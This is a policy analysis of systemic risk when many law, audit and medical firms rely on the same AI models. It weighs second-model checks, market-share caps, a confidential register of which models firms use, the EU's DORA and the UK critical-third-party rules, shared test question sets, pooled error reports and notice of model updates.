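Market shares don't show whether investors now receive more independent judgments. Article 8c tests independence mainly through ownership and control. It bars the two agencies from belonging to the same group, for example, but not from using similar methods and data. Before the financial crisis, separately owned agencies gave AAA ratings to the same securities, which later failed. Competition for customers can also undermine a second rating, as the studies of Fitch's growth suggest. An AI rule that only required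 models from two different companies would have the same weakness. The Google and Writer models described earlier would have satisfied it, even though their errors were almost identical.

### A similar rule for small firms

A regulator could require every small firm to check important answers with a second model. Suppose a professional asks ten questions a day, or about 2,300 a year. On the assumptions behind the first table, the two models would disagree on about 106 of them. Resolving these at half an hour each would take 53 hours and reduce the number of wrong answers given to clients from 46 to about 20. If a second product cost £3,000 a year, as in the earlier insurance example, supplying one to each of the 8,928 law firms in England and Wales would cost about £27 million a year.

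Spending roughly two hours to avoid each mistake could be worthwhile, but that is not a strong argument for making the check mandatory. Most of the benefit goes to the firm and its own clients, so a firm that understood the figures would have reason to check voluntarily. And if every firm chose the same two products, their remaining errors would be as correlated under the rule as before.

The case for a rule is stronger where the benefit goes to other people, as it does when a firm chooses a less common model. A regulator could cap the share of firms that use any one model. But a solicitor choosing software can't know whether a model has reached the cap, and vendors would have to turn customers away once it had. Small firms that adopted AI late could be left with only the models still below the cap.

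A cap might move some firms to a worse model. Suppose it moved half of the 1,000 firms from a model that was wrong on 4% of questions to one that was wrong on 6%. The average number of wrong firms would rise by a quarter, from 20 to 25, while the standard deviation would fall only from 98 to about 91. A cap looks better if the models are about equally accurate, as in the hiring simulation in which employers did best with recent models from different companies.

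Using a second supplier also makes confidentiality harder to protect, because another company may hold clients' documents, with its own contract, security and rules on keeping data. A firm could remove the names and send only the legal question, but the second model might then miss a mistake that depended on the facts. Some clients also forbid their lawyers to use particular suppliers, so a law requiring a second supplier would need exceptions.

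A rule that binds vendors would avoid several of these problems, because a vendor can test models on thousands of questions, negotiate one set of data terms and spread the cost over all its customers. Harvey already sends different pieces of work to different models. The rule could exempt vendors that serve fewer than a certain number of firms, so that it didn't burden new competitors. It could also let vendors choose between spreading questions across models and checking high-stakes answers with a second model.

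Even if a regulator required vendors to use several models, they might all choose the same few. Developers that sell directly to lawyers, as Anthropic does, would have to buy answers from a rival or persuade the regulator that two of their own models made sufficiently different errors. The regulator would then need to limit how often the models could fail together on professional questions, which is harder than checking that they come from different companies. Detecting small differences in how often models fail together can take thousands of test cases, and each model update could change the result.

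The evidence so far doesn't justify requiring every small firm to buy a second model. Requiring large vendors to check a short list of dangerous answers would be easier to defend, and the check wouldn't have to involve another model. For an appeal deadline, the vendor could compare the answer with the current legislation, which doesn't depend on the model's training data. Knight and Leveson recommended a similar approach in 1986. They observed that hardware engineers look for causes that could make several parts fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to keep failures independent.

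## Disclosing and monitoring which models firms use

Capping a model's market share, pricing the risk of a shared mistake and warning the affected firms all require knowing which firms use the model. At present, that information is split among different companies. A law firm knows which product it bought and how it uses it, the application vendor knows which model runs the product, and the model's developer may know only the vendor. Model disclosure means telling clients, insurers or regulators which foundation model and version a product or service relies on.

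### What a register would have to record

The developer's name shows which firms would lose service if a government order or commercial dispute stopped that company. The model and version show which firms may have received the same wrong answer. The cloud host matters because two developers can rent space in the same data centre. The fallback model, which the product switches to when the first one fails, shows whether a firm could keep working. A register also needs to record the task and how heavily the professional relies on the answer. The table shows four invented firms.

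| Firm | Product | Model and version | Cloud host | Fallback model | Task | Answers the professional checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | A | X, March | North | Y | Leases | All |
| Birch | B | X, March | North | None | Appeal deadlines | Few |
| Cedar | C | X, June | South | Z | Tax relief | Half |
| Dale | D | Y, May | North | X | Wills | All |

A register that listed only product names would show four firms using four different products. Adding columns for model and host would show that Ash, Birch and Cedar all depend on model X, and that Ash, Birch and Dale all depend on the host North. If X's developer withdrew it, Ash and Cedar could switch to other models, but Birch would have no alternative. Dale would lose its backup, perhaps without noticing.

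The last two columns show who would be harmed. If the March version of X gives an outdated appeal deadline, Birch's clients are at risk because Birch checks few answers. Ash uses the same version but only for leases, so the mistake doesn't affect it.

No firm could fill in its whole row alone. It would take the least work for each vendor to file one entry per product and each firm to list its products, its tasks and how much it checks. If 1,000 firms used ten products, ten vendor entries would supply the technical details for all 1,000 firms. A vendor such as Harvey, which sends work to several models, would have to list each model and the tasks it handles.

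### Who should receive the information

A client who knows which model a solicitor uses can seek a second opinion from a firm that uses a different one. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, if the correlation between the two models' errors is 0.40, this lowers the second firm's chance of repeating a wrong answer from 50% to about 21%.

However, the solicitor's letter would not show that client whether ten other firms used the model or 8,000. Even if every firm told every client, the information would sit in thousands of separate files, and nobody would count how many firms used each model. Cecchetti and colleagues propose labels on financial products to show where companies have used AI, but these have the same limitation.

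A professional regulator could combine the answers from the firms it supervises, warn those that use a faulty version and decide which products to test first. But it would not see whether another profession relied on the same model. Insurers need the data to limit their exposure to a single model's failure, but each sees only its own customers. If ten insurers each covered 100 of the 1,000 firms, each could learn that all its customers used the same model but not which models the other 900 firms used.

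A confidential central register could cover several professions and all their insurers. Its staff could publish totals, such as the share of conveyancing firms that depend on each model, without naming any firm. They could also warn firms about faults, much as a manufacturer does in a product recall. If one firm discovered that a model was giving an outdated appeal deadline, the staff could write the same day to every firm that used that version for litigation. They could issue these warnings without deciding how much concentration is too much.

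### The register that EU financial firms keep

The closest existing precedent is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It covers regulated financial businesses such as banks, insurers and investment firms, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*.

The act requires each business to keep a register of all its contracts for information and communication technology services and show it to its supervisor on request. Before signing a contract that supports a critical or important function, the business must assess whether the supplier would be hard to replace. It must also check whether it already has contracts with the same supplier or a closely connected one, and whether a long chain of subcontractors would make the service hard to monitor.

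*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out standard templates for the register. A business gives its direct supplier a rank of 1 and subcontractors higher numbers. A bank that bought an AI product would therefore rank the vendor 1 and the model's developer 2 or higher. But the bank has to record a subcontractor only if it underpins a service that supports a critical or important function, so the developer behind a minor drafting tool may not appear. Records are linked by contract, company, business function and type of service. A supervisor could use those links to find every bank that had recorded a particular developer, but not to find the banks running a particular faulty version of its model.

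The EU's three financial supervisory authorities used the registers to choose which suppliers to oversee directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how they collected the data, assessed how important each supplier was and how easily customers could replace it, and let the suppliers respond. The assessment includes businesses that use a supplier only through a subcontractor, as many firms do with foundation models.

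In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable. An overseer can inspect a critical supplier, demand information from it and recommend changes.

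DORA is mainly about concentration risk, which it defines as the unavailability, failure or "other type of shortfall" of a supplier or a group of related suppliers. A wrong answer might count as a shortfall, but a bank doesn't have to find out whether two unrelated suppliers make the same mistakes. EU legislators also decided against strict caps on dependence because they thought caps might hinder business and restrict freedom of contract.

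### The British regime, and a profession left out

In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers to the financial sector are "critical third parties". The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had been watching the sector's growing dependence on a few suppliers since 2017, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024). The first four designations, of companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, took effect on 13 July 2026. Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee had recommended earlier that year that the Treasury designate AI suppliers as well as cloud hosts.

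The regulators oversee only the resilience of the services these companies provide to UK financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). A solicitor whose software runs on Amazon's cloud may benefit if Amazon makes that cloud more reliable for banks. But neither regime covers most law firms, accountants or medical practices, so nobody uses either one to count how many of them depend on the same model.

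The EU has considered extending DORA to auditors, but in December 2025 its three supervisory authorities advised against it. They accepted that existing audit rules refer to digital resilience only generally and indirectly (Regulation Tomorrow's *Joint ESAs report in response to the Commission's consultation*, 2025). But they reasoned that an audit is not part of a client's daily operations, so a problem at the auditor wouldn't directly interrupt a bank's services. They also expected the extension to raise fixed costs and audit fees and to reduce the choice of auditor (A&O Shearman's *ESAs advise against extending DORA to statutory auditors and audit firms*, 2025). Accountancy Europe, the profession's European body, had objected that DORA would duplicate rules auditors already follow (XBRL International's *DORA's list lands as scrutiny of critical ICT third-party providers begins*).

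The argument about daily operations is convincing for outages, but it doesn't apply when auditors keep working and all miss the same accounting trick. The argument about fixed costs is even stronger for a four-partner firm, and is a good reason not to copy DORA's full requirements into the professions.

### What professional bodies require

Professional bodies' AI rules mostly cover how an individual professional treats a client. In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised lawyers to understand the limits of the AI tools they use and to check the output as carefully as the task demands. Lawyers need a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from what its users enter. They must also tell clients about AI use in some situations, including when a client asks or when the output will influence a significant decision in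 the case. The advice doesn't require them to name the underlying model. Some American judges have gone further and ordered lawyers to identify the AI tool used for a court filing, but each disclosure gives a product name for a single case.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority holds firms responsible for their work whether or not they used AI. It can examine a firm's system closely when it has a reason to. In 2025 it authorised Garfield AI, a firm that recovers small debts mainly through AI, after seeking assurances about checks for errors. The system was not allowed to propose case law. But this review covered only one unusual firm, which was applying for authorisation.

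The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, published guidance in June 2025 on using and documenting AI in audits. Its review of the six largest audit firms, published at the same time, found that they did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality. Small practices are unlikely to measure this effect if the largest firms don't.

Britain's General Medical Council applies its ordinary professional standards to doctors who use AI. The US Food and Drug Administration comes closer to keeping a register, because it publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. In 2025 the agency said it would look for ways to mark devices on the list that use foundation models. Even then, the list would not show which practices use each device, and it would leave out general-purpose assistants that don't count as medical devices.

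No professional body appears to record which models firms use across a whole profession. The Solicitors Regulation Authority could start doing so at little cost, because solicitors already renew their practising certificates every October and firms already answer its questions about workforce diversity. It could ask every firm, instead of a sample of 138, which AI products it uses, for which tasks, and how it checks the output.

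### What developers must tell vendors

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give some of the necessary information to companies that build products on them. Developers must document the model's intended tasks, capabilities, limits, release date, architecture and type of training data, and keep the documentation up to date. Developers of free open-source models are largely exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

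Under this duty, a legal publisher that builds on Claude should receive the documentation, but the duty doesn't require the publisher to pass it on to a sole practitioner, let alone to the practitioner's client. A register's operator could therefore ask vendors for facts that most of them should already have. The register would still need its own legal basis in Britain, where the Act does not apply to a vendor that sells only to British firms.

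### Shared test questions

A register shows which firms use the same model, but not whether different models make the same mistakes. The Google and Writer models described earlier would have had separate entries despite making almost identical errors. Cecchetti and colleagues rank the difficulty of monitoring first among the features of AI that can worsen systemic risk, ahead of concentration and model similarity.

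A professional body could test every widely used product each month with the same set of questions. Suppose the set had 3,000 questions with answers a computer could check, such as deadlines, tax rates and drug doses. If an update raised a product's error rate from 4% to 6%, the number of wrong answers would rise from about 120 to 180, which is too large an increase to attribute to chance. A firm that asked 30 questions of its own would expect an increase from 1.2 to 1.8 wrong answers, which is too small to notice.

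The same test would also show how often products get the same questions wrong. If two products were each wrong on 4% of questions and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about five of the 3,000. If their errors had a correlation of 0.40, both would be wrong on about 51. Staff could read those 51 questions and look for a common cause, such as a recent change in the law.

Writing the questions would take 1,500 hours at half an hour each, or about ten minutes for every law firm in England and Wales. The body would have to keep most of them secret, because a vendor that knew them could tune its product to pass. It should also use ordinary customer accounts so that vendors couldn't give the tests special treatment. Questions on disputed points of law would be much harder to include, because someone would have to judge each answer.

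Financial specialists see some value in this approach. In October 2025 Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, helped run a workshop for more than 50 experts from finance, government and universities. Participants could pick two answers when asked what would most strengthen resilience against the failure of outside suppliers. According to OSFI's *FIFAI II*, 52% chose legislation on AI providers, 44% chose common testing and certification, and 33% chose more disclosure. The poll reflects the opinions of a small group, many of them from the industry, and is not evidence that any of the measures works.

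### Pooled reports and notice of changes

Only 4% of the workshop's participants, or about two people, chose mandatory incident reporting. Yet pooled reports can reveal patterns that no single organisation could see. Third parties caused about a third of the ICT failures covered by the first annual report on DORA incidents (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). But such reports mostly concern disrupted or compromised systems, so a model that runs normally but misreads a statute may never appear in them. The researchers who studied pymetrics have called for monitoring across employers for a similar reason.

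Firms may be reluctant to report advice that could lead to a negligence claim. But when the shared model in the 1,000-firm example makes a mistake, about 500 professionals catch it before it reaches a client, so they have nothing to hide. If just 1% of them reported it, the pool would receive about five matching reports, with a 96% chance of at least two. Someone could then warn the other 500 firms. American aviation has used a similar system since 1976. NASA collects reports of errors and near misses from pilots and removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

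If vendors gave notice of model changes, professionals would know when to check outputs more carefully. Under DORA, contracts for important services must require suppliers to report any development that could materially affect their ability to meet agreed service levels. If a contract promises only that a product will be available 99.9% of the time, an update that makes its answers worse may not trigger that duty. A professional body could write a standard clause that also covers accuracy and requires the vendor to give the date of each change, the old and new versions, and its test results. Vendors that stage their updates could send the notice before most customers receive the change. Vendors would have to limit notices to changes of model or large changes in test results, or professionals would soon ignore them.

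### Objections to disclosure

If every law firm in England and Wales spent half an hour a year on its part of a register, that would take about 4,500 hours and, at £100 an hour, cost about £450,000. Giving each firm a second AI product would cost roughly £27 million a year. The work would be much greater if small firms had to trace their own supply chains, as DORA expects of banks, so vendors should supply the technical details.

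Vendors might object that their choice of models is a trade secret, since a rival could learn something from knowing which model handles which task. The trade press already reports many of these choices, and a confidential register would protect the rest. Vendors also wouldn't have to disclose their instructions to the model, which contain much of their own work.

Model versions change too quickly for a yearly form to track. A form completed in May 2026 would have missed both the release of Claude Fable 5 and its suspension in June. Vendors could instead update their entries automatically and log which version produced each answer. The log would be most useful after a mistake was discovered, when a firm needed to know which earlier files to reopen.

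A detailed register would also help attackers. A criminal who knew that 600 conveyancing firms depended on one vendor and one host would know where an attack could do the most damage, and the attack on CTS showed that such a failure can badly hurt house buyers. Publishing only totals reduces this danger, but the register itself would become a target. Its operators should therefore collect no client information and only the technical details needed to trace a shared fault.

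The most serious objection to disclosure is that it might not change anyone's choice. Before the financial crisis, investors knew which agencies had rated each mortgage security, and they kept buying. A solicitor who learned that 70% of other firms used the same model might find that reassuring, since choosing a popular tool is easier to defend after a mistake. Participants in the Canadian workshop generally thought that the market should determine the choice of supplier, and OSFI reports that diversification is hard to impose because alternatives are limited and leaving a vendor is difficult.

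Recalls and warnings would still work if every firm kept its current model, because they depend on finding the affected firms. Disclosure would make firms' choices more varied only if someone rewarded or penalized firms based on the models they reported. For example, an insurer could charge less to firms that used a less common model of similar accuracy, but a small firm would switch only if the saving outweighed the trouble of changing its software.
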